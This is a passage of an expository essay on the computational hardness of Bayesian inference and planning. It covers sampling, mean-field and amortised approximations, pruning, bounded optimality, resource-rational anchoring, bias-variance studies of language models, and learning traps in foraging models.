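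Approximate inference is also hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate a posterior probability with any guaranteed error below 0.5. An answer of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the truth, so no fast method can guarantee a smaller error than that guess unless P equals NP. The result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three parents per variable.

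To see why, suppose a fast method always came within 0.49 of the right probability. Take a logical formula with variables A, B, C and so on, and use the method to estimate the probability that A is true given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has A true. If it is less than 0.5, the real probability is below one, so some solution has A false. Fix A at that value and do the same for each remaining variable. If the formula has a solution, you would find one after a single estimate per variable.

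Planning is harder still when the decision-maker cannot see the state of the world. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared planning with visible and hidden states. If the state is always visible, the time needed to find the best policy grows only as a fixed power of the number of states, because all plans that reach the same state can share the rest of the calculation. If the decision-maker sees only clues, the best action may depend on the whole history of clues, so plans can't share calculations as easily. They proved that this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Even after unlimited computation in advance, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best policy on the spot. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning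 and related stochastic optimization problems* later showed that when the planning has no fixed end, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists.

All these theorems concern methods that must work on every problem of a given kind. A method that fails this standard can still be fast on most of the problems people care about. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the practical benefits we would expect if P equalled NP. So the theorems do not show that a particular brain or program must fail at a particular task.

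### Why approximation alone is not enough

Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian have often answered the complexity results by saying that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this answer is incomplete. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, meaning the most probable combination of hypotheses given the observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.

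Programs that approximate Bayesian inference often run fast and perform well, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on a restricted set of inputs, for which the problem is tractable. Anyone who claims that the mind approximates therefore has to name the restriction. One well-studied restriction is on *tree width*, which measures roughly how many variables one must consider together during inference in a network. It is small for a chain of causes, however long, and large for a densely connected network. If tree width is small and each variable has only a few possible values, even exact inference is fast, so the mind would have no need to approximate.

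Approximation does help in other cases. Kwisthout's later paper found that the conditions that make approximation tractable differ from those for exact inference. One of them limits how far a variable's parents can shift its probability. The season changes the forager's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, a ratio of four. In the network for the logical puzzle, probabilities jump from 0 to 1, so the ratio has no limit. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) showed that random sampling can give guaranteed accuracy in reasonable time if such ratios are modest and there are few pieces of evidence. This holds even when the network's structure makes exact inference intractable. Huggins concludes that inference becomes hard when variables are close to deterministic, and that real randomness makes it easier.

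### A few random samples

A decision-maker can randomly sample possible states of the world according to their probabilities and act as if the sampled states were the only possibilities. The resulting estimates are noisy. With ten samples, the estimated probability of a fifty-fifty event is typically off by about 0.16, and cutting this error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

Rare events cause larger mistakes. Suppose an action gains 1 unit in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 200 in the remaining case. It loses about 1 unit on average, so the right choice is to avoid it. Someone who imagines ten cases has a 90% chance of missing the disaster, and will then take the action. If the disaster does appear among the ten, it seems at least ten times as likely as it really is, and the action looks far worse than it should.

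Rare evidence also makes sampling difficult. The simplest way to sample from a posterior is to simulate cases from the prior and discard those that don't match the evidence. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, this takes about a million simulations for each usable sample. Other samplers avoid this waste by starting from a guess and adjusting it step by step, but their answers are biased towards the guess if they stop too early.

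### Simplified posteriors and the alarm with two causes

Another approach replaces the true posterior, p, with the closest match, q, from a simpler family. The *mean-field* method requires q to treat the unknowns as independent. The doctor's thirty conditions then need only thirty probabilities. As *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) sets out, the method chooses the q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

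KL(q‖p) = sum over all states s of q(s) × ln[q(s) / p(s)]

The divergence is zero when q and p are identical. The total in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which takes so long to compute, only adds a constant to the divergence, so one can find the best q without knowing that total.

Suppose a factory alarm sounds, and exactly one of two equally likely faults, a broken pump or a stuck valve, caused it. Let q be a distribution in which the two faults are independent, with probability a for the pump fault and b for the valve fault.

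| Pump broken | Valve stuck | Exact posterior p | Independent match q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.5 | a(1 − b) |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | (1 − a)b |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | ab |
| No | No | 0 | (1 − a)(1 − b) |

If q gives any probability to a state that p rules out, the ratio q/p is infinite there, and so is the divergence. Both ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) must therefore be zero, so either a is 1 and b is 0, or the reverse. Each solution has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, so the method becomes certain of one fault, and which one depends on where the fitting started. Setting a = b = 0.5 gives the correct probability for each fault separately, but it puts a quarter of the probability on both faults occurring and a quarter on neither, so its divergence is infinite. The reversed measure, KL(p‖q), is lowest at these values, but computing it requires averages over the true posterior, which the method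 was meant to avoid.

Suppose an engineer has time for one repair. Fixing the pump costs 10, fixing the valve costs 30, and choosing the wrong repair leads to a shutdown that costs another 100. With the exact posterior, the expected cost is 10 + 50 = 60 for the pump repair and 30 + 50 = 80 for the valve repair, so the engineer should fix the pump. If an approximation puts all its probability on the valve, the engineer expects to pay 30 for the valve repair and 110 for the pump repair, and so fixes the valve, which is the worse choice under the exact posterior.

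The false certainty does more harm if a test costing 5 can identify the fault. Testing first brings the expected cost down to 5 + 20 = 25. But an engineer whom the approximation has made certain of either fault sees the test as a waste of 5 and skips it.

The complete certainty comes from assuming that exactly one fault is present. Suppose instead that, given the alarm, there is a 5% chance that both faults or neither are present, with those two cases equally likely. The best independent match then gives one fault a probability of 92% and the other 8%. If that chance is above about 12%, the best match gives each fault a probability of 50%. The strength of the link between the unknowns also matters in larger models. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) argues that mean-field methods should recover the right amount of uncertainty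 when the links are weak enough overall, and that earlier reports of overconfidence came from models with stronger links.

The method can also understate the uncertainty about separate quantities while overstating the uncertainty about their combination. Suppose a joint bill shows fairly precisely what two flatmates spent together, but not how they split it. Let the uncertainty about each person's spending follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and let the two amounts have a correlation of −0.9, since more for one means less for the other. The exact variance of the total is 0.2. The mean-field approximation shrinks each person's variance from 1 to 0.19, yet gives the total a variance of 0.38, nearly twice the exact figure. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a standard form of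 regression, where the method's predictions for new cases like those in the training data are on average less certain than the exact ones.

### Learned guesses and stored values

A system that answers many similar questions can learn to go from evidence to posterior in one step. Researchers call this *amortised inference*, because the computation spent on learning is spread over all later uses. The learned rule is reliable only for questions like those it was fitted to. For example, a forager that never made more than one attempt a day might learn that its belief in a good season should be 0.5 + 0.3 × (successes − failures). This rule is exact on such days, giving 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. After two successes, it gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability, when the exact answer is 0.94. Unlike sampling noise, this error does not average out, because the rule gives the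 same wrong answer every time.

A similar shortcut exists for choosing actions. *Model-based* choice looks ahead using a model of the world, while *model-free* choice relies on running estimates of past reward. A model-free system stores one such estimate for each action in each situation, picks the action with the highest estimate, and updates the estimates with the prediction-error rule from Redish's model of addiction. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) points out that this needs few resources because the learner has to remember only a single prediction.

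However, model-free learning responds slowly to change. Suppose a model-free forager has learned that an attempt is worth 0.6 in a good season, and the season then turns bad, so that attempts are worth −0.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value takes seven attempts, on average, to fall below zero. A model-based forager that sees snow can stop at once, because its model connects snow with bad seasons and bad seasons with failure. The model-free forager can't use the snow as a warning unless it has foraged in snow before.

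A higher learning rate speeds up the response but makes the forager overreact to bad luck. At a rate of 0.5, a single failure moves the stored value from 0.6 to −0.2 and the animal gives up, although one attempt in five fails even in a good season. Bruckner and colleagues describe a better learner, which would learn fast when an option is new or the world may have changed, and more slowly as it gains experience.

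*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) uses stored values to explain a difference in moral judgements. People are much less willing to endorse pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five workers than flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, although the outcomes are identical. Crockett suggests that pushing people has brought punishment and distress since childhood, so pushing has a low stored value, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. Crockett also thinks a built-in reflex against acting when harm is expected may contribute. We can't tell from the difference in judgements alone how much each factor matters.

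### Cutting off the search

A planner that does use a model can save effort by looking only a few steps ahead. Stopping at ten steps instead of thirty reduces a billion branches to 1,024, but the planner then misses anything that happens after the tenth step. It can also *prune*, or abandon a branch as soon as it looks bad. Suppose one option yields nothing, and another loses 2 now but gains 5 at the next step. A planner that prunes at the first loss values the second option at −2 and turns down a net gain of 3. Crockett describes human pruning as a reflex that persists even when it is counterproductive.

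Pruning may also explain why people judge it worse to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop the trolley than to divert the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing. In the trapdoor case, the man's body has to stop the trolley to save the workers, so his death comes before the rescue on the same branch, and pruning at the death removes the rescue too. In the side-track case, the man's death is on a separate branch, so a planner can prune it without losing the rescue.

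A planner can reduce these errors by using a stored value at the point where it stops looking, instead of counting everything after that point as zero. In the example with the loss of 2, it would choose correctly if it had stored a value above 2 for the situation just after the loss. But it can learn that value from experience only by accepting the loss at least once.

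## When a shortcut counts as a failure

All of these shortcuts produce some wrong answers, so a wrong answer does not show that a shortcut was bad. A useful standard must be one that some real system can meet. The replacement test for the three foragers swapped in exact inference without counting the computation it requires. That was fair to the forgetful forager, which only had to multiply or divide its odds by four after each attempt and saved almost no computation by ignoring three successes. It would be unfair to a doctor weighing hundreds of linked conditions, because no brain or computer could finish the exact calculation.

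### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed such a standard, *bounded optimality*. They first explained why other definitions of rationality fall short. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, as if working it out took no time. A weaker definition requires only that a program eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that meets this definition finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead look for the ideal amount of thinking before each decision, but that search also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

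Russell and Subramanian's solution was to judge programs rather than single actions. Take a machine M, the set L of all programs it can run, and a set of environments E with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that results when the machine runs program l in those environments. The world keeps changing while the program thinks, so V already includes the cost of delay. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

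l* = the program l in L for which V(l, M, E) is greatest

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can run only a finite number of different chess programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

The best program depends on the time available as well as on accuracy. In the paper's numerical example, one procedure takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5 on average if it finishes, and another takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The slower procedure is better with a deadline at 8 seconds, but only the faster one finishes with a deadline at 6 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the slower procedure finishes 30% of the time and earns 0.21 on average. The faster one finishes half the time and earns 0.25, so the less accurate procedure is the better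 choice.

Because the standard averages over environments, a bounded-optimal program can still make a plainly wrong choice in a particular case. The standard also depends on the machine, so a rule of thumb that is ideal for a slow processor may be a poor choice for a fast one.

### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the same idea to the human mind in *Resource-rational analysis*. Researchers using their method list the strategies a mind could follow and how much time and effort each takes. They then work out which strategy gives the best result after subtracting for that time and effort, and compare it with what people do.

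Anchoring has been the main test case. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People's estimates of the true percentage then leaned towards the wheel's number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

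Stopping early can be sensible if adjustment takes effort. Suppose an estimate starts at 100, the right answer is 40, and each step of thought closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Suppose also that the effort of each step counts as much as two units of error.

| Steps | Estimate | Error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 8 | 47.4 |
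| 11 | 58.8 | 18.8 | 22 | 40.8 |
| 20 | 47.3 | 7.3 | 40 | 47.3 |
| 30 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 60 | 62.5 |

The first step removes 6 units of error, and each later step removes a tenth less than the one before. The eleventh removes 2.1 units, slightly more than the penalty for taking a step, and the twelfth would remove only 1.9, which is less than the penalty. It is therefore best to stop after step 11, even though the estimate is then 58.8 and still has a bias of 18.8. Someone who took thirty steps would do worse overall than someone who took none.

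This calculation assumes that the thinker knows the size of the gap, which would mean knowing the answer. A real person could at best choose a number of steps that suits problems of this type. Anyone who always takes 11 steps leaves 31% of the gap uncorrected, so the bias grows with the distance between the anchor and the truth.

The psychologists' own model replaces the fixed steps with a random search. According to *Pause before action*, the search repeatedly tries a small change to the current estimate, and is more likely to keep the change if the new value is more probable than the old one. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) found in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that such a search supports reasonably accurate decisions long before its answers stop depending on the starting point. The best time to stop can therefore be while the estimate is still biased towards the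 anchor. Lieder (2017) reports in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that the model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring. Earlier experiments had shown, for example, that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all make people adjust less.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the theory by controlling the penalties for time and error. Participants saw a bus timetable, examples of past departures and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger's bus would leave. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error, and in others they faced both penalties or neither. The theory predicts the most adjustment when only errors are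 penalized, the least when only time is penalized, and an intermediate amount when both or neither are.

The results for the 24 people who understood the task followed that order. They moved 57.8% of the way from their apparent starting guess to the true departure time when only errors were penalized, 19.6% when only time was, 42.5% when both were, and 43.6% when neither was. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the anchor, and people again adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were.

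These figures are better evidence for the predicted direction than for the claim that people stop at the best point. Each day's delay was partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%, and the gap between 57.8% and 100% does not measure anchoring. A perfect score on a trial also earned only one cent, so participants' own impatience may have mattered as much as the official penalty for taking longer.

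The theory also explains where people stop adjusting better than it explains where they start. Nobody should start an estimate from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder suggests that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for choosing 65, so the number is a useful clue. If so, the bad starting point comes from a habit that is reasonable elsewhere, and only the incomplete adjustment is a computational shortcut.

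### Pruning that persists when it is costly

People adjusted their estimates less when thinking carried a higher penalty. Pruning, which means abandoning a line of thought when it looks bad, seems less responsive to penalties. Huys, Eshel and colleagues studied pruning in 46 volunteers in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012). The volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each. Every move won or lost a fixed sum, and they had to plan sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. They began the main task only after they had learned the layout well enough to reach a target box in nine out of ten trials.

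Most moves gained 140 or 20 pence or lost 20, but a few carried a large loss, which was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the 140-pence group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss, so a person who never looked beyond one could still earn as much as possible. With the smaller losses, the best route often went through the loss to a large gain. From one box with three moves left, for example, the best route around the loss came to −20 pence in both the 140-pence and 70-pence groups. The route through the loss also came to −20 in the 140-pence group, but it came to +50 in the 70-pence group.

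Huys and colleagues compared several models of how people planned:

- In the *look-ahead* model, a person considers every sequence to the end. It predicted 77% of choices.
- The *discount* model adds a fixed probability of stopping at each move and counting everything beyond as zero.
- The *pruning* model has separate stopping probabilities for large losses and for all other moves. If the probability at a large loss is 0.6, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, when the true total is +70.
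- The best model added an attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards in the past, even when too few moves remained to collect them. It predicted 91% of choices.

In this last model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop thinking ahead when they reached a large loss than elsewhere. The tendency was no weaker in the groups for which it was expensive, and it cost the 70-pence group the most income. However, each group had only 15 or 16 people and the analysis covered 24 sequences per person, so it could have missed a modest adjustment.

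A distorted objective might have produced the same avoidance. A person would value the route at −100 if they ignored a gain of 140 that followed a loss of 100, or if they counted the gain but felt the loss as −240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that let each person weight every gain and loss differently. In one model, people felt large losses about 1.4 times as strongly as equal gains, but the models still needed pruning to explain the choices.

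The volunteers did not always prune at a loss. When the loss was small enough to be worth taking, they could accept it at the start of a three-move problem, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Pruning at a fixed rate can produce this pattern, because the chance that a person has stopped thinking ahead grows with every move.

Among these healthy volunteers, those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more at large losses. An earlier theory by Dayan and Huys had linked pruning to serotonin, a brain chemical that may help inhibit behaviour in the face of punishment. The theory proposed that people prone to depression rely heavily on pruning and lose it during an episode, when they dwell on bad possibilities they would normally cut off.

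In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) tested the second part of the theory in 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy ones. Both groups pruned strongly at large losses, and to the same extent. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. Among the depressed participants, severity was unrelated to pruning. An intervening study had already failed to replicate the original link between pruning and mood.

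The result is evidence against the theory for mild and moderate depression, which most of these patients had. It is weaker evidence about harmful pruning, because Faulkner and colleagues used only the 140-pence loss, for which pruning costs nothing. Depressed people might still differ in how well they refrain from pruning when it is expensive.

### How much error comes from inference itself

Both experiments tested for a particular shortcut. Another approach is to measure how much of a system's total error arises during inference and determine whether that error is systematic or random.

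Jeffrey Beck and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that systematic errors can look random. Suppose two gauges measure the same quantity, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 9. The best estimate gives the reliable gauge nine-tenths of the weight and has a variance of 0.9. Someone who simply averages the two gets a variance of 2.5, almost three times as large. Their calculation is perfectly repeatable, and their answers vary more because they give too much weight to the unreliable gauge's errors, but an observer might blame a noisy brain. Beck and colleagues proposed that most of the variability in people's behaviour in complex tasks arises this way. They reasoned that a brain can reduce noise by averaging across many neurons, which would not correct a wrong calculation.

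Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) measured the sources of error in a simpler task, where people combined several ambiguous visual cues to decide which category had produced them. They separated errors in seeing the cues, combining them and selecting a response. Errors in combining the cues accounted for most of the suboptimal choices. About two-thirds of that share came from random imprecision, and the rest from consistent departures from Bayes' rule. These results support Beck and colleagues' view that inference is a major source of error, but suggest that much of that error is noise after all. The task may explain the difference, since a simple rule for combining cues gives people fewer ways to make a systematic mistake.

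Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made a similar split for language models released in 2025. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. If the right answer is 40, a model that always answers 50 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 30 half the time and 50 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, all from variance. Averaging many answers would correct the second model but not the first.

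On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but this explains only part of the rise. When Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were much less consistent than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the share due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

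Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal. Their tasks offer limited support for that comparison, because they chose tasks where they thought the training objective was close to the intended one, and they expect bias to dominate where the objective is badly specified. High variance also doesn't prove that a model's computation is noisy. On the multiple-choice tests, each run began with a different random set of worked examples, so a model that gave irrelevant examples too much weight would have produced scattered answers, like the person who averages the two gauges.

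More computation corrects only some kinds of error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on a stricter score that requires a model to answer every variant in a group correctly four times out of four. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions that it got right only sometimes.

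Switching from low to high reasoning effort raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. The returns to effort can also diminish quickly, as in the anchoring example. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain.

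Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers in the study involved misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. A model that misreads an image can reason correctly at length from a false premise, which would explain why extra thinking helped so little. Some errors came after the reasoning. Of 132 errors in simple text procedures, nearly all by small models, 42 were in responses that worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

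### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

In the anchoring example, stopping at step 11 was optimal because each step carried a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 4, the best stopping point would be step 4, and with a penalty of 0.5, step 24. With any penalty above 6, the best policy would be not to think at all. A researcher who sees only where a person stopped can always find a penalty that makes the choice optimal, so the claim that people use their resources well would be impossible to refute.

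Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) took up this kind of objection in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, a review published with replies from other researchers. They described eight classes of suboptimal decisions about what people see and hear, and discussed the criticism that claims of optimality are too flexible. They advised their field to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

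Defenders of resource rationality can answer that researchers do not have to use the behaviour they want to explain to infer how people weigh time, effort and error. Lieder and colleagues set the weights on time and error in advance. Others have directly measured how much people want to avoid mental effort. Andrew Westbrook and colleagues (2013) offered people a choice between a demanding memory task and an easier one for less money, and adjusted the payment until people found the two offers equally attractive. The difference in pay is the amount people would give up to avoid the extra effort.

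An effort penalty or computational limit estimated in one task should also predict behaviour in another. Bruckner and colleagues model people as updating a belief by drawing a small number of mental samples. Drawing too few should bias people towards a starting point that someone else supplies (an anchor), and make them repeat their previous answer when they start from their own. Among people who did both tasks, those who repeated themselves more in one were more biased towards the anchor in the other, as the model predicts. Both biases were also stronger in children and older adults, which fits the idea that they draw fewer samples.

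These methods narrow the range of values a researcher can assign to mental effort, though they still leave some choice. Participants' tiredness and boredom can affect the measurements, and a value measured in a memory task may not apply to planning a route. But even a rough estimate makes the theory testable. If people pruned only because the effort they saved was worth the money they lost, they should have pruned less when pruning lost them more money, and Huys and colleagues found no sign that they did.

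### A criterion for failure

A shortcut is a failure if the system could have used an alternative that gives better results on average across the situations it has to handle, even after accounting for the time and computation needed to choose and run it. Evaluators must settle the objective, the range of situations and how to weigh time and computation before they look at the system's choices. If nobody can name a better procedure that the system could run, the shortcut is inexact but not a failure.

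By this criterion, a person in the anchoring example who regularly stops after three steps is using a bad shortcut. The total cost is 49.7, and continuing to step 11 would reduce it to 40.8. The factory engineer who treats the two faults as independent also fails, because the exact calculation covers only four states and takes almost no computation. The same approximation might be the best choice for a plant with thousands of interacting parts.

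Whether an AI model's shortcut counts as a failure depends on how much a mistake matters. Suppose that passing the strict test on a group of questions is worth 100 units to a user of Gemini 4 Carbon. High effort then adds up to 42 units per group on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only 3 on visual ones. If the extra computation uses resources worth 10 units per group, low effort is a failure on the mathematical questions and the right choice on the visual ones.

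Whether pruning counts as a failure depends on the setting. In the 140-pence group, it was a good shortcut because it saved effort without reducing earnings. In the 70-pence group, avoiding the loss with three moves left could cost a person 70 pence, while looking past it meant considering only four more continuations. Pruning there was a failure unless avoiding that extra effort was worth more than 70 pence. The experiment cannot show whether the habit itself is a failure, because that depends on how often large gains follow large losses in the rest of people's lives. If they rarely do, a fixed reflex may be the best program available to a human brain, and the volunteers lost money because the task differed from the conditions the reflex suits.

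## How correct learning from a bad history goes wrong

Pruning may be a reflex that works well in most of life but fails in a particular experiment, and beliefs can fail in the same way. In the failure that Schulz and Dayan call the wrong environment, a system has the right objective and updates its beliefs correctly, but its past does not represent the situation it now faces. For example, the pessimistic forager moved from a region of mostly bad seasons to one of mostly good ones.

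A history can be unrepresentative because the upbringing or training data was unusual from the start, as with a person raised among swindlers. The world may also have changed since. Schulz and Dayan describe a child who learns in an unstable home to take rewards at once, and who stays impulsive after moving to a home where people keep their promises. Bad luck alone can also make a history unrepresentative, since about one in ten foragers that try three times in a good season will fail at least twice.

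More experience of the same kind would help the unlucky forager, whose errors would average out, but it would not help the child. Another year in the unstable home would make the child more confident in a lesson that does not apply in the new home.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. The learning environment is *kind* if the two settings match closely and *wicked* if they differ systematically. Random noise alone does not make an environment wicked.

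The main example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants, having seen how past employees' scores related to their performance. If the scores are noisy but the new applicants resemble the past employees, the environment is kind, and a larger sample will improve the manager's predictions. The environment is wicked if the manager has never hired anyone with a low score and so cannot know how such people would have done. It is also wicked if the local university has quietly lowered its admission standards and the best candidates no longer apply, or if everyone the manager hired had an excellent mentor, which made the test look better than it was. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help with any of these problems.

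The manager who rejects all low scorers has partly created the wicked environment. Hogarth and colleagues give the grimmer example of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

A changing environment can still be kind if the learner has had the chance to learn how it changes, as people learn the cycle of the seasons. But a kind environment does not guarantee correct beliefs, because a small sample can be misleading. The forager that fails twice in three attempts may have reasoned perfectly. Hogarth and colleagues attribute any error made in a kind environment to the person, for instance to combining information badly, which seems too strong when samples are small. The wrong environment class of failure therefore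 covers more than wicked environments.

### When more evidence corrects a bad prior

Suppose something makes the pessimistic forager try at every opportunity in a good season. Ten attempts typically bring eight successes and two failures. Each of the six extra successes multiplies its odds of a good season by four, for a total factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. The forager's initial odds of 1 to 9 become about 455 to 1. A forager that started with odds of one in a million would usually reach even odds after about seventeen attempts.

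If there are finitely many possible states, a learner's belief in the true one generally approaches certainty as long as the learner gave it some probability at the start, however small, and keeps receiving evidence that distinguishes the states. A bad prior can therefore last only if it rules out the truth or if that evidence stops.

A prior of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood. The forager from the earlier example believes that attempts succeed only 40% of the time even in a good season and, say, 20% of the time in a bad one. The true rate this season is 80%, which its prior rules out. Each success doubles its odds of a good season, and each failure reduces them by only a quarter. It soon becomes certain that the season is good, because 40% is the closer of the two rates it considers possible. But it still expects to fail more often than it succeeds,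 so it will rest whenever it has the choice.

Learners often fail to allow for change in the world. After twenty successes, a forager that assumes seasons never change puts the odds that the season is good at about a trillion to 1. If the season then turns bad, failures must outnumber successes by twenty before the forager returns to even odds. That takes about 33 attempts on average, during which it loses about 20 units. If the forager had allowed for a 1% chance of a switch at each step, its belief in a good season would never have risen above 0.99 before an attempt, and three failures in a row would have brought it below 0.5.

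A learner can stop getting evidence because it stops looking for it. A *learning trap* is a false belief that survives because it keeps its holder from gathering the evidence against it. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) describes this pattern in anxiety disorders, where people who overestimate a threat avoid safe situations and so never test the belief. In Schulz and Dayan's machine example, some control algorithms act less when they are uncertain, which can prevent learning altogether and make the whole system shut down. Trading programs can shut down this way when buying and selling suddenly surge, which makes the market swings worse.

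The pessimistic forager fell into its trap partly because it made each choice without considering later ones. A learner that plans ahead and values information correctly does better, but it can still end up with a false belief.

### A forager that has to learn how fast the world changes

The full model of Trimmer and colleagues keeps the same payoffs and the success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but the season may switch between good and bad at each time step. The switching probability is either 0.4, which gives seasons an average length of 2.5 steps, or 0.01, which gives an average of 100. At each step, there is also a 0.001 chance that the switching probability itself changes.

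The forager behaves as if it knows these numbers, because evolution has adapted it to them. It does not know whether the season is good or whether switching is fast, and starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely. After each attempt, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then follows the strategy with the highest long-run rate of reward, which the researchers computed by working backwards from the value of each possible future belief.

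After 1,000 steps, when the averages had settled down, these shares of foragers were trying:

| Season | Fast switching | Slow switching |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% | 91% |
| Bad | 61% | 18% |

When seasons switch quickly, information about the current season goes out of date almost at once, so foragers behave much the same in good and bad seasons. Foragers can track the season well when switching is slow, but even in good conditions that are unlikely to change soon, 9% of them rest when they should try, although all of them follow the best possible strategy.

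Most foragers that were resting in good conditions had entered them recently and did not yet know that conditions were good. If good conditions last, the share of foragers that try approaches 100%. No forager rests forever. The longer it rests, the more likely it is that the season has changed since its last attempt, so its belief in a good season drifts back towards 0.5 even while it learns nothing.

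The speed of this drift depends on how fast the forager thinks the world changes. If the switching probability is a, each step of rest multiplies the belief's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2a, which is 0.2 for fast switching and 0.98 for slow. Starting from a belief of 0.2, a forager that was sure switching was fast would reach 0.44 after one rest, while one that was sure it was slow would need about eighty. The best strategy is to try again sooner than that, because finding a good season that may last a hundred steps is worth risking a few failures. Even after a very long run of failures, the forager rests for only 13 steps before it tries again.

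This explains the model's oddest result, that a long run of success can make a forager give up for longer. Five successes in a row make slow switching nearly four times as likely as fast switching, and twenty make it about 300 times as likely. If five failures then follow, fast switching becomes nearly twice as likely as slow for the forager with five successes, but slow switching is still more than twenty times as likely as fast for the forager with twenty.

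Both foragers correctly conclude that the season is probably bad, putting the probability of a good season at about 0.12 and 0.06. After one step of rest, the forager with the shorter run of success raises its estimate to about 0.30 and soon has reason to try again. The other raises its estimate only to about 0.08, because it has learned that conditions persist and the latest evidence is that they are bad.

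A forager that has only ever failed also has reason to think that the season is bad and lasting, and it rests for longer than one that had twenty successes before the same number of failures. Success is therefore not worse preparation than no success at all, and the shortest rests follow a short run of it. The result depends on good seasons being as likely to end as bad ones. Trimmer and colleagues point out that if the two probabilities differed, the forager might instead learn from a long run of success that the world is generally favourable, and it would then be slower to give up.

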